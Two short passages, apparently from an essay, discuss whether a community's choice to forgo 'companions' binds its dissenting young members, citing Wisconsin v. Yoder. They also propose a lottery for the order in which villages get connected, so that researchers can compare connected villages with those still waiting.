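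Some members of a community may disagree with its choice. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, some of whom might want to become pianists or astronauts. The sixteen-year-old village girl who wants a companion has a similar claim to be asked. Protection should at least leave her able to learn about life elsewhere and to go there.

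These safeguards make the community a less clean comparison group, since the people who most want companions can leave. Forced isolation would give the cleanest comparison, but it is also the hardest arrangement to defend. When a government cannot connect everyone at once, however, a fair comparison is sometimes possible without holding anyone back for research. If the government has money to connect only twenty of a hundred willing villages each year, it could draw lots for the order. Because only chance would decide which villages went first, researchers could compare connected villages with those still waiting for up to four years.
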